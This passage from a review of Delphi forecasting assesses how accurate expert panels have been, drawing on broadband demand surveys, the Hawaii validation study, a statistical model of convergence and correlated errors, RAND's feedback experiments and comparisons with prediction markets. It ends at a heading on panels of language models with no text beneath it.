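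The 1997 panel did better with information services, a category that included electronic newspapers and information retrieval. Stordahl and Rand thought that the growth of the Internet between the two surveys had made panelists more interested in these services. The category containing video telephony, which covered only video calls and conferences, fell to 6 percent. The survey had no category for panelists who expected people to spend their evenings writing messages to friends.

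However, the ranking is a poor test of the panels. The organisers wanted to know which services would lead people to buy a fast connection, but Eurostat recorded what Internet users did. People can read e-mail or check a bank balance over a slow line, so high use of these services does not show that they led people to buy broadband. The 2012 figures also do not cover teleworking or video, the panels' two favourites.

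A classical Delphi, in which panelists draw up the list themselves, might have produced better categories, or the same ones, since the organisers and panelists worked in the same field.

### The Norwegian panel of 1998

Istad and Stordahl sent questionnaires to people who planned to attend a conference on broadband. About 90 people attended, but only 28 answered the first round and 17 the second. The researchers chose experts because they thought households would struggle to answer complicated questions about a service they had never used, as the Canadian consultants had argued.

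The Norwegian panel expected much higher demand than the European panel had a year earlier. At 4,000 kroner a year, the Norwegians thought 25 percent of households would subscribe, against 15 percent in the European survey. Istad and Stordahl were uneasy about this because the response was low and most panelists did research on broadband and multimedia, but they added that Norway had better networks than most of Europe and had adopted ISDN and mobile telephones quickly. European demand in 2010 turned out well above the 1997 forecast, so the Norwegians' optimism was at least in the right direction. The forecast of a more cautious, more varied panel would have been easier to defend but might have been less accurate.

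Their enthusiasm led to less accurate forecasts for new technologies. They expected 8 percent of households to have mobile broadband at 2 Mbit/s by 2005. At the end of 2004 Telektronikk described third-generation mobile networks as only recently under construction in many countries, so that date was almost certainly too early. They also expected about 10 percent of broadband subscribers to connect through power lines by 2010. At the end of 2003 Western Europe had roughly 12,000 such connections among more than 18 million households with broadband, and the technology still caused too much radio interference.

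So the same 17 people may have been right to be optimistic about broadband but wrong to be optimistic about two ways of delivering it. Lowering all their forecasts because they were enthusiasts would have made some more accurate and others less accurate.

### Sixteen years of forecasts in Hawaii

Ono and Wedemeyer (1994), in *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique*, tested a wider range of forecasts than the broadband surveys, which concern one product. They returned to a Delphi about communication in Hawaii from 16 years earlier, asked 25 communication experts to judge how 24 trends and 17 events had turned out by 1991, and compared the answers with the old forecasts. The trend forecasts were significantly correlated with the experts' assessments. The original panel had accurately forecast about half of the events that could be evaluated. Ono and Wedemeyer concluded that the results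 support using Delphi for long-range forecasting.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. With 24 trends, a correlation of about 0.4 is statistically significant, but at that level the forecasts explain only about a sixth of the variation in the outcomes. Even a high correlation would not prove accuracy. If a panel forecast growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent for three trends and the real figures were 20, 40 and 60, the correlation would be perfect, but every forecast would be half the real figure. The result is evidence that the panel had some idea of which trends would be stronger than others, which can help a planner decide where to look first.

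Having half the events happen means the panel was well calibrated if it had given each one a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date, but it is a poor record if the panel had said they would all happen. The sample is also small. Even if all 17 events could be evaluated, getting eight or nine right is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

Ono and Wedemeyer compared the forecasts with experts' assessments of the situation in 1991. This is reasonable for trends that official statistics don't cover, but the experts may have shared assumptions with the earlier panel, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than a comparison with subscriber counts would.

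*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), a market research paper, describes a much less favourable review than the one in Hawaii. Researchers contacted the contributors to a 1969 Delphi and asked them to review their own predictions after eight years, half as long as Ono and Wedemeyer's interval. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. The study is not known to have concerned telecommunications, so it is not included in the count here.

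### Studies that cannot be scored

Several better-known studies do not count toward the score, for different reasons. *The Future of the Telephone Industry, 1970–1985*, which Paul Baran and A. J. Lipinski wrote for AT&T in 1971, is left out because the catalogue of its publisher, the Institute for the Future (IFTF), does not say that it used a Delphi panel. Its forecast period ended long ago, so it would otherwise be a good case. Baran and Olaf Helmer helped to found IFTF, so its staff certainly knew the method, but that is not enough reason to count the report.

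Bell Canada used Delphi in the 1970s. Canadian consultants doubted the value of its mixed panels only three years after the company published its 1976 study, and they did not compare forecasts with outcomes.

David Wright's study of the market for office switches in 2000 has a clear date and a product that companies could count, but it did not use a panel of separate experts. Wright estimated demand across North America, with a closer look at central Toronto, from seven viewpoints, and used a procedure "based upon" Delphi to make the seven estimates consistent. He presented it as a way to apply the method when individual experts on each viewpoint are unavailable. This may be a sensible way to check a market estimate, but without separate experts answering and revising, we cannot use it to judge whether a panel of experts forecasts well, even if the final figure was right.

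The Münchner Kreis, a German association for communications research, ran the largest and most recent panel, an international Delphi of more than 550 experts on information technology and media up to 2030. Its results depend less on a few people than those of the Norwegian panel of 17, but a larger panel does not correct an error that most experts share. The Münchner Kreis forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked for another four years.

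That leaves only the 1994 and 1997 European surveys and the Hawaiian study as confirmed Delphis whose forecasts have been broadly compared with later events. The Norwegian survey adds a couple of forecasts that we can partly check. The European surveys shared an organiser, a region and a subject, so they are closer to one test than two. There are few cases partly because Delphi surveys are not used very often, as Stordahl mentions in his thesis, and partly because a project that funds a forecast for ten or fifteen years ahead has usually ended by the time the forecast can be checked.

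| Study | Panel | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European broadband, 1994 | About 100 experts, ten countries | 2000–2010 | 20% of households by 2010 | About 61% in the EU | Too high for 2000, much too low for 2010 |
| European broadband, 1997 (Stordahl and Rand) | 36 experts, then 32 | 2000–2015 | 20% by 2005, 45% by 2010, after adjustment | 23% in early 2005, about 61% in 2010 | Close for 2005, too low for 2010, too high on speed |
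| Norwegian broadband, 1998 | 28 experts, then 17 | 2000–2010 | Mobile broadband in 8% of households by 2005 | Networks still under construction in late 2004 | Too high on mobile; household total not scored |
| Communication in Hawaii (Ono and Wedemeyer) | Delphi from 16 years earlier; 25 experts judged the outcomes | 1991 | 24 trends and 17 events | Trends correlated; about half of the events right | Not reported |
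| Telephone industry, 1971 (Baran and Lipinski) | Delphi not confirmed | 1985 | Not counted | – | – |
| Bell Canada, 1970s | Researchers, educators, welfare workers, students, housewives | – | Not scored | – | – |
| Office switches, 1998 (Wright) | Seven viewpoints, no ordinary panel | 2000 | Not counted | – | – |
| Münchner Kreis | More than 550 experts | 2030 | Unresolved | – | – |

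## Why revision can narrow disagreement without reducing error

The 1997 broadband panel's answers moved much closer together between rounds, but nobody can tell whether they became more accurate. A few lines of algebra show how a panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

### A model of one revision

We can split each panelist's error into two parts. The shared error is the part that all the panelists have in common, perhaps because they all relied on the same mistaken market report. The individual error is what is left, and it differs from person to person. If *T* is the true year, *b* the shared error and *eᵢ* the individual error of panelist *i*, that panelist's first answer is

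*xᵢ* = *T* + *b* + *eᵢ*

The organisers send everyone the median, *M*. Suppose each panelist moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it, where 0 means ignoring the median and 1 means adopting it. The second answer is then

*xᵢ′* = (1 − *w*)*xᵢ* + *wM*

If every panelist moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the median *M*, the gap between any two panelists is multiplied by (1 − *w*), and so is the interquartile range. But the panelists stay in the same order, and the one in the middle was already at *M* and does not move. The new median is therefore still *M*, with the same shared error as before.

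Suppose a machine will arrive in 2030, and five experts say 2028, 2032, 2040, 2050 and 2070. Their median is 2040, ten years too late. If they share an error of ten years, their remaining individual errors are −12, −8, 0, 10 and 30 years. When all five move halfway to the median, they answer 2034, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2055. The interquartile range falls from 18 years to 9, but the median stays at 2040 and every answer is now later than 2030. Two more rounds like this would cut the range to just over two years.

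The experts may not all move by the same fraction. If the two with the earliest forecasts don't change them and the other three move halfway, the mean improves from 2044 to 2040, but the median stays the same.

### Crossing the median

Dalkey pointed out in 1969 that if every panelist simply adopted the median, they would agree completely and the median would be exactly where it was. For it to change, somebody has to cross it, or the panelist in the middle has to leave it. (In a panel with an even number of members, it can also shift a little if one of the two middle panelists moves more than the other.)

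A written rationale could move an expert's estimate across the median. If the expert who said 2050 is convinced by the reasons of the one who said 2028 and changes to 2034, the median falls to 2034, which is four years late. But a persuasive rationale can also be wrong. If the expert who said 2032 reads the case for 2070 and changes to 2048, the median rises to 2048, which is 18 years late.

| What happens in round two | Answers | Interquartile range | Mean | Median |
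|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 2028, 2032, 2040, 2050, 2070 | 18 years | 2044 | 2040 |
| All move halfway to the median | 2034, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2055 | 9 years | 2042 | 2040 |
| Two earliest hold firm, the rest move halfway | 2028, 2032, 2040, 2045, 2055 | 13 years | 2040 | 2040 |
| Two latest hold firm, the rest move halfway | 2034, 2036, 2040, 2050, 2070 | 14 years | 2046 | 2040 |
| A good rationale persuades one expert | 2028, 2032, 2034, 2040, 2070 | 8 years | 2041 | 2034 |
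| A bad rationale persuades one expert | 2028, 2040, 2048, 2050, 2070 | 10 years | 2047 | 2048 |

The interquartile range narrows in every case where anyone revises their answer, including the one where the panel becomes much less accurate. Organisers who see only the answers cannot tell from the narrowing which case applies.

### Individual scores and the group's score

When all five experts move halfway, the two best forecasters get worse and the two worst get better. The average individual error falls from 14.8 years to 12. A researcher who scored each panelist separately would report an improvement, even though the panel's forecast is still 2040.

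*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) sets out the general rule behind this, the diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of a group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the organisers feed back the mean, 2044, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The average squared error falls from about 422 to 252, but the variance falls from about 226 to 56. The difference is 196 both times, the square of a 14-year error, so the group's mean is no more accurate. The median gets worse, moving from 2040 to 2042, because the middle expert has moved towards the mean.

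The theorem does not imply that organisers should seek variety for its own sake, because adding a wild guess to the panel raises the average error as well as the variance. It does help to explain why researchers disagree about whether seeing other people's estimates helps. According to *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017), some find that it reduces diversity without reducing collective error, while others define group performance differently and find a benefit.

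Whether revision reduces error also depends on the scale used to measure error. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, model people who are drawn towards the group's mean with strength α and back towards their own first answer with strength β. Each person eventually moves a fraction α/(α + β) of the way to the mean, which is the *w* of the simpler model. The arithmetic mean does not change, apart from random noise. But Mavrodiev and Schweitzer measure error in ratios, which suits quantities that people misjudge by a factor of ten, and therefore use the geometric mean, which rises whenever the spread shrinks around a fixed arithmetic mean.

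For example, suppose three people estimate a service's subscribers, in thousands, at 10, 100 and 1,000. The geometric mean of their estimates is 100 and the arithmetic mean is 370. If all three move halfway to 370, the geometric mean rises to about 313, which is much closer to the truth if the true number is 300 but much further from it if the true number is 80. In the model, influence can help only a group that starts too low, and strong influence can push even that group past the truth. Delphi organisers avoid this drift if they feed back the median and use it as the forecast.

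### What a larger panel cannot remove

Averaging reduces individual errors because some are too early and others too late. It does nothing to the shared error. Let σ be the standard deviation of one panelist's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two panelists. The variance of the average of *n* forecasts is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

In the model, the shared error has variance ρσ² and each expert's individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over a larger panel reduces only the individual part. If σ is 10 years and 30 experts make independent errors, the standard error of their average is about 1.8 years. If ρ is 0.5 instead, it is about 7.2 years.

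| Panelists | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculate how many independent experts a panel is equivalent to as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the panel size and ρ is the correlation between experts' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, 30 experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and no panel of any size is equivalent to more than two. Organisers would therefore gain almost nothing by adding 970 people to a panel of 30. They would gain more by finding 30 people whose errors are less alike.

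The formula understates the error of a panel that is always too hopeful, because it treats the shared error as equally likely to be early or late on each question.

Is a correlation of 0.5 realistic? *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) cites an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising pages, and correlations above 0.8 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between forecasts, which can be high because the forecasters are accurate. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) provides a better check because it used questions with known answers and recorded whether each expert's estimate was above or below the truth. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts in a nuclear safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents.

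Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, which was less dependence than they thought many people would expect. But those panels tended to have more test questions, so some of the others may have had too few to reveal dependence. Kallen and Cooke's scoring also ignores the size of an error. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.32 between such scores implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors. A ρ of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable assumption, though it surely varies a good deal between subjects.

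Experts make similar errors partly because they have had similar training and see the same data. Even experts who look at different data may make similar errors. In Broomell and Budescu's model, if two experts each rely on a single, different indicator, their forecasts are as correlated as the indicators, apart from random noise. One forecaster of broadband demand might study computer sales and another Internet subscriptions, but if sales and subscriptions have always risen together, the second forecast adds little information.

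### Whether informed panelists hold firm

The best-known explanation of how feedback could improve a forecast is that well-informed panelists keep their answers while the others change theirs. Rowe and Wright attribute this theory to a 1987 paper by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté, but Dalkey had already divided his panelists into "holdouts" and "swingers" in 1969.

Suppose a fraction *h* of the panel, the holdouts, keeps its answers, which have a mean of *H*. The rest have a mean of *S* and move a fraction *w* of the way towards the whole panel's mean. The panel's mean then shifts by *wh*(1 − *h*)(*H* − *S*), towards the holdouts' mean but never past it. If the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the panel's, the panel's mean must therefore improve, as Dalkey showed with a diagram.

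The gain in accuracy can be very small. If one expert in a panel of 30 knows better and holds firm, and the other 29 start 20 years away and move halfway to the panel's mean, the mean improves by about four months. The argument also concerns the mean, but most Delphi organisers report the median, which does not change when experts move towards it without crossing it.

People also hold firm for reasons other than knowledge. Someone whose answer is already near the median has little reason to change it, and Dalkey's holdouts tended to be near the median. Rowe and Wright describe a rival theory in which the least confident panelists move most, so the panel improves only if confidence matches expertise. Bolger and Wright (2011) warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that confidence may instead be a sign of status. A panelist with money in the technology may also refuse to move. Knowledge of a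 subject does not guarantee a better forecast either, and the engineers who expected electronic mail to beat fax were wrong.

A firm panelist's extra influence on the result can help even when that panelist knows nothing special. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, model this influence by giving one person's first answer a weight ω and the rest of the weight to the plain mean. In the example of five experts, if ω is one third, the mean of 2044 improves when the influential panelist gave one of the three earliest answers and gets worse when it is either of the other two. With long-tailed answers like these, giving extra weight to a randomly chosen panelist is more likely to help than to harm, because it usually reduces the weight of the extreme answers. A panel that uses the median already limits the effect of extreme answers.

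### Conditions for a gain

Bolger and Wright argue that a Delphi panel becomes more accurate only if panelists far from the truth revise their forecasts more than those close to it, and mostly in the right direction. Four testable conditions make this more likely.

1. The panelists' first answers are independent. Anonymity does not guarantee this, because, as Dalkey remarked in a 1975 chapter, "They could have read the same book the day before." Organisers can ask some questions with known answers and measure how far the errors go together.

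2. Different panelists know different things. Suppose five well-calibrated experts start from even odds and each arrives at a two-thirds chance that an event will happen. If their evidence is separate, Dalkey's formula gives a combined probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent. If they all read the same report, it is still two thirds, and further rounds have no new information to spread. Researchers can test this by giving some panels identical facts and dividing the facts among the members of others.

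3. Confidence goes with knowledge. Organisers can ask panelists how sure they are in the first round, then check whether the surest were the most accurate and whether they moved least.

4. The feedback includes reasons. A median shows panelists where their colleagues stand but gives them no way to judge who is right. Researchers can randomly assign panels to see the median alone or the median with rationales, and compare the errors.

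Feedback also needs an error to correct. If the first answers are independent and centred on the truth, a panel of 30 is already close, and Almaatouq and colleagues note that social influence then has nothing to improve. Feedback is most promising when the panel's first median is badly wrong and some members know why. If all of them have made the same mistake, nobody can write the rationale that would correct it.

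## Experiments on feedback and revision

To test whether feedback makes a panel more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers and a comparison group that gets no feedback. Real Delphi studies seldom have either. A RAND team used both in 1968, and most later experiments are variations on theirs.

### Students and almanacs

Dalkey and five colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer factual questions whose answers could be checked in an almanac. They asked, for example, how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students would not know the answers but could make informed guesses. The team ran ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 people and collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. Between rounds, the students saw their group's median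 and quartiles.

First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, they moved much closer together and the medians improved a little, a gain Dalkey described as much less dramatic than the convergence. On 220 questions for which he compared the rounds, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51, or nearly a quarter. In each of the eleven groups he compared, at least as many medians improved as worsened, and he put the odds of this happening by luck at less than one in a hundred.

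The gain was small partly because many first medians were already close to the truth. Feedback tended to make very accurate first medians worse, so it would be better to skip feedback on those questions. Dalkey found that first medians had smaller errors on average when the group's answers were close together, and when its members rated their own competence on the question highly. When the average self-rating was 3 or more on a scale that usually ran from 1 to 5, and the answers were close together, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15. With self-ratings in the same range but very scattered answers, it was off by a factor of almost 5.

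The spread of forecasts is a much poorer guide to accuracy after feedback. For a given spread, errors were larger in round two than in round one, so a group that started out in close agreement was usually more accurate than one that came to agree after seeing the median. Agreement in the first round is therefore the better basis for judging a Delphi forecast, but many organisers don't publish first-round results.

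### Rethinking without feedback

People's answers might improve simply because they answer twice. Dalkey tested this by asking two groups to reconsider their answers without seeing anyone else's, one after 24 hours and the other after half an hour. Both groups then got ordinary feedback before a third round. A control group for the 24-hour experiment had feedback from the start.

| Change in the median, 20 questions | Better | Same | Worse |
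|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer after 24 hours, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Same group, after feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Control group, after feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Second answer after half an hour, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Same group, after feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone did not help and that the same groups improved once they had feedback. The half-hour group's results fit this conclusion, but the 24-hour group did better on six questions and worse on six. With 20 questions per test, the table is fairly weak evidence that feedback matters.

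Later researchers found the opposite. Rowe and Wright cite two studies, Boje and Murnighan (1982) and Parenté and colleagues (1984), in which groups that answered again without feedback did at least as well as groups that received it. In most of these experiments, the feedback was only a mean or median.

### Feedback against discussion

RAND also wanted to know whether questionnaires beat meetings. Ten graduate students working there for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions in four rounds of questionnaires and ten by discussion. In the discussions, the students had to draw a leader at random, list every relevant fact they knew, work out several estimates from those facts and then try to agree. They agreed on all but one question. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 questions and the discussions on seven. If the two methods were equally good,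 chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. Their median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time, and the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Dalkey concluded that discussion makes a group's estimates less accurate more often than not, but this experiment shows only that it did little good.

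He relied partly on a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, who had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators a short time ahead. Groups using Delphi were more accurate on 13 indicators, and groups free to work as they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked the Delphi groups to meet and agree on some of the forecasts, and their answers got worse on seven of nine indicators.

Sackman thought the comparison unfair. Campbell's discussion groups had no leader, not even an elected one, and had to keep to a timetable modelled on the Delphi rounds, with a fixed time for each indicator and an open vote at every meeting. The 16 indicators also tended to move together, so they were not 16 separate tests. And Campbell never checked whether either kind of group could forecast better than a simple extension of the recent trend. That check is important for any panel that forecasts from good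 data. Sackman cites a study of eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output between 1953 and 1963. The forecasts missed by $10 billion on average, while forecasts that repeated the previous year's increase would have missed by $12 billion.

Sackman also cited a counter-example from 1970, in which Farquhar set a complicated software estimating task and the groups that met did substantially better than the Delphi groups. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, describes the same study but adds that the difference was not statistically significant.

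### Sackman's attack and the replies

Sackman argued more broadly that Delphi produces agreement through conformity. Once panelists have seen the median, he wrote, they have in effect been told the "correct" answer, and their later answers are no longer independent judgments. He compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a completely dark room with a single stationary point of light. The light seemed to drift because there was nothing to compare it with. People gave very different estimates of its movement when they were alone. When they heard one another's estimates in groups of two or three, they settled on a common figure within a few sessions, about as many sessions as a Delphi has rounds.

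OBrien cites three studies in which researchers gave Delphi panels false first-round results, and in all three the panel's average moved towards the invented figure. So an organiser can produce a shift without supplying any real information. Still, someone who is unsure of an answer and believes that 20 colleagues have settled on a different one has a good reason to change it.

Unlike Sherif's light, which never moved, Dalkey's almanac questions had true answers, and these had some influence on how students revised their estimates. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their estimates more. Dalkey described two forces, the pull of the median and a much weaker pull of the truth. Conformity therefore explains most but not quite all of the revision in his experiments. The small remainder, which is due to the truth, is what a Delphi organiser wants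 from feedback.

Sackman also doubted the value of experts. He cited a comparison in which 26 experts on communications and related subjects and 25 housewives forecast the future of home communication services, and the two panels' forecasts differed remarkably little. But this shows only that the two panels agreed, and both may have been wrong. He also cited a 1950 study that did score its forecasts for accuracy. The better-informed half of the forecasters got about 56 percent of short-term predictions right and the rest about 50 percent, a small difference that could easily have been chance.

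He also complained of snap judgments. As a panelist in a study for Bell Canada, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. Answering quickly may do less harm than this suggests. When Dalkey varied the time allowed for almanac questions, students did best with about 30 seconds and somewhat worse with one or two minutes, though he warned that this might not hold for forecasts of technology.

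Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to the responses in 1975. According to OBrien, Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost wholly on misconception, though he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and wanted more research. Twiss, another critic of the report, thought its conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed, because RAND itself had published them.

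Twiss had a point, since Sackman had looked at about 150 Delphi studies but scored none of them. Sackman himself wrote that he had only suggested, not proved, that most of their results were unreliable. In a milder review three years after the exchange, OBrien concluded that the method was still unproven after 25 years of use and that other methods might work better for some tasks.

### Counting the studies

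By the 1990s there were enough experiments for Rowe and Wright to count how often the final answers of Delphi panels were better than simple averages, taken either from separate groups or from the panels' own first rounds. Delphi was better in 12 studies and worse in two, and two showed no substantial difference. Against ordinary discussion groups, it was better in five studies and worse in one. Their summary also reports one tie with discussion groups, but their text names two, as does their earlier and fuller review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999).

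The score of 12 to two is less decisive than it looks. Researchers reported a significant gain in five of the 12 studies, and two of those five may be separate analyses of the same data. Rowe and Wright call the support from the other seven qualified. In five of these, Delphi was better more often than not, or better by a margin that chance could explain. In the other two, it was better only under certain conditions. For example, Jolson and Rossow (1971) asked staff of a computing company and naval personnel to estimate quantities inside and outside their own fields. Accuracy rose over the rounds on the subjects they knew and fell on the others.

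Delphi clearly lost two of the comparisons. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that Delphi panels got worse between the first round and the last on seven items out of eight, and Boje and Murnighan's panels did so on three out of four. In one of the ties, Sniezek (1990) had given everyone on a panel the same information, so the panelists had nothing to learn from one another.

Woudenberg reviewed much of the same literature in 1991 and came to a very different conclusion. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of using judgment, and he thought that panels converged mainly because the statistical feedback put pressure on people to conform.

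The answer depends partly on what counts as a win. Delphi wins 12 of the 16 studies if small, statistically insignificant advantages count, but at most five if only significant ones do. Counting studies also ignores the size of the gain, and Rowe and Wright acknowledge that the differences are not always large and may not justify the time and expense.

Reviewers also disagree about which experiments are fair tests. Rowe and Wright count Gustafson's study against Delphi, but OBrien considers it inconclusive because the participants received their written feedback in one another's presence, which removes much of the privacy a Delphi is supposed to provide. Rowe and Wright's tally includes neither Campbell's favourable result nor Farquhar's unfavourable one.

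The experiments also may not have tested Delphi at all. *Delphi* (1991), a review that Rowe and Wright wrote with Fergus Bolger, points out important differences between the usual laboratory version and the original idea. Experimenters mostly used students instead of experts, asked almanac questions instead of requesting forecasts, and gave only a median as feedback instead of reasons. Rowe and Wright liken this to entering a Pekinese in a race to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. This is a reasonable defense of Delphi, but if the laboratory panels were too unlike real ones for their failures to count, their 12 successes should not count for much either.

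The evidence is also thin for such a popular method. Hader (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, repeats a 1979 estimate that there had already been about 1,500 Delphi studies, but Rowe and Wright's main count includes only 16. Hader also found that the evaluation of the studies' quality was still incomplete.

### Medians, reasons and majorities

Dalkey's team expected written reasons to help. In one experiment, students whose answers lay outside the interquartile range had to explain them, and the whole group saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group saw only medians and quartiles. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate. The summer students also exchanged reasons, and their accuracy was highest in the second round and then declined, but that experiment had no control group to show whether the reasons caused the decline. Dalkey suspected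 that exchanging opinions soon stops being useful and that hard information might work better, but he did not test this.

Rowe and Wright got a different result in 1996. They compared panelists who answered again without feedback, panelists who saw means and medians, and panelists who saw the others' reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to move them towards the truth. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their forecasts. Best (1974) had also found that feedback worked better when reasons were added to averages.

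Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Dalkey's students saw the reasons alongside the median, which may have drawn their attention away from the reasons. They also read reasons only from the people with extreme answers. And reasons for a guess about telephones in Africa are probably less useful than reasons for a forecast by someone who has studied the subject. Organisers could test the first explanation by withholding the median until panelists had read the arguments and revised once.

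Dalkey similarly proposed telling each panelist only their own position in the group, such as the 80th percentile. That would give them a reason to reconsider without a target to move toward.

In 2011, Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on panelists who changed their forecasts. This suggests that a lone expert with a good argument may not persuade a panel. Although anonymity hides who holds an opinion, panelists can still see how many people hold it.

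Asking panelists how sure they are does not reliably identify the experts among them either. In Dalkey's experiments, the correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and the subgroup of students who rated themselves highest was never more accurate than the whole group. Rowe and Wright list four later Delphi studies that found no relation between self-ratings and expertise, and two that found some.

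Even so, Dalkey got promising results when he asked some students for a range instead of a single number: a low figure with a 25 percent chance of being too high, a middle figure, and a high figure with a 25 percent chance of being too low. After feedback, one of these groups improved on 14 questions out of 20 and got worse on five, while its control group improved on seven and got worse on one. A larger group of 30 improved on ten and got worse on only one, the best result of the series, though it had no control group. Students found the extra work easy. Organisers can also use the ranges to see how uncertain each panelist is.

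### Crowds that can see each other

Psychologists and network scientists have since run similar experiments without calling them Delphis. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, and let them revise several times. Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every individual answer, and some saw neither. Estimates converged in the groups that saw others' answers, and the students became more confident, but the collective estimates did not become more accurate. A Delphi organiser who asks panelists for their confidence after the last round might therefore record a rise in confidence without any improvement in the forecast.

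Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a better result in 2017, in online experiments with over a thousand people in networks where each person could see the estimates of a few others. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate over the rounds, because people with better first estimates changed them less. When everyone saw the estimate of one central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, and the group improved only if this was also towards the true answer.

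The studies differ partly because of how they measure accuracy. Lorenz's group judged the crowd on a logarithmic scale, and the section on revision showed how the choice of scale can turn a gain into a loss. Becker's experiment is of more practical use to organisers because their choices can give a panelist a central position. No panelist has one in a Delphi where everyone sees the median, but an organiser creates one by circulating a single particularly eloquent rationale or revealing what a famous panelist thinks.

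Discussion after private answers carries the same risk. The nominal group technique works much like the modified Delphi that health researchers use. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which the nominal group technique was more accurate than Delphi, one in which Delphi was better, and three with no notable difference. They preferred Delphi mainly because it is cheaper and nobody has to travel.

### Markets, polls and test questions

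In 2011, Graefe and Armstrong compared Delphi directly with prediction markets. They assigned 227 people to meetings, nominal groups, Delphi panels or markets and asked ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. On individual questions, Delphi matched the meetings on eight and beat them on two, while the markets were worse than the meetings on three and never better. Delphi was also more accurate than a plain average of the first estimates. This was a hard test for markets, which work by rewarding people who know something others don't, because the questions did not call for scattered knowledge.

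The best evidence on real forecasts comes from a tournament about world politics that American intelligence agencies funded. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events over two years, either by trading in prediction markets or by taking part in prediction polls. In a prediction poll, forecasters state a probability, can change it at any time until the question closes, and then receive a Brier score. Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams that could share information.

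Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls became more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the combined probability away from 50 percent because each forecaster had only part of the evidence. The polls did best relative to the markets at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

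As in a Delphi, people in a team poll see one another's forecasts and reasons and then revise. But in a team poll, forecasters can update when news arrives rather than waiting for the next questionnaire, and they learn how well they scored. Delphi organisers could copy both features. The researchers also found gains from weighting some forecasters more than others, whereas a standard Delphi weights everyone equally.

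Rowe and Wright defend equal weights by arguing that organisers seldom know which experts are good forecasters. Roger Cooke's method, which engineers and risk analysts use, addresses this by testing the experts. Each expert answers questions from the field that the organisers know the answers to or will soon learn, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The scoring first rewards experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, then those whose ranges are narrow. Experts who do badly on the first measure may get no weight.

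Colson and Cooke (2017) used some of the test questions in 33 studies to weight the experts and the rest to score the combined estimates. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were somewhat better calibrated on the held-back questions. Delphi experiments also support giving better performers more weight. Larreché and Moinpour (1983) got better estimates by keeping only the people who did best on an outside measure of expertise, but not by keeping the most confident.

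Cooke's method requires no feedback between experts, so an organiser could combine it with Delphi or use it instead. Its weakness is the test questions, because an expert who can accurately estimate next year's chip sales may be no better than others at forecasting the middle of the century.

### Panels of language models

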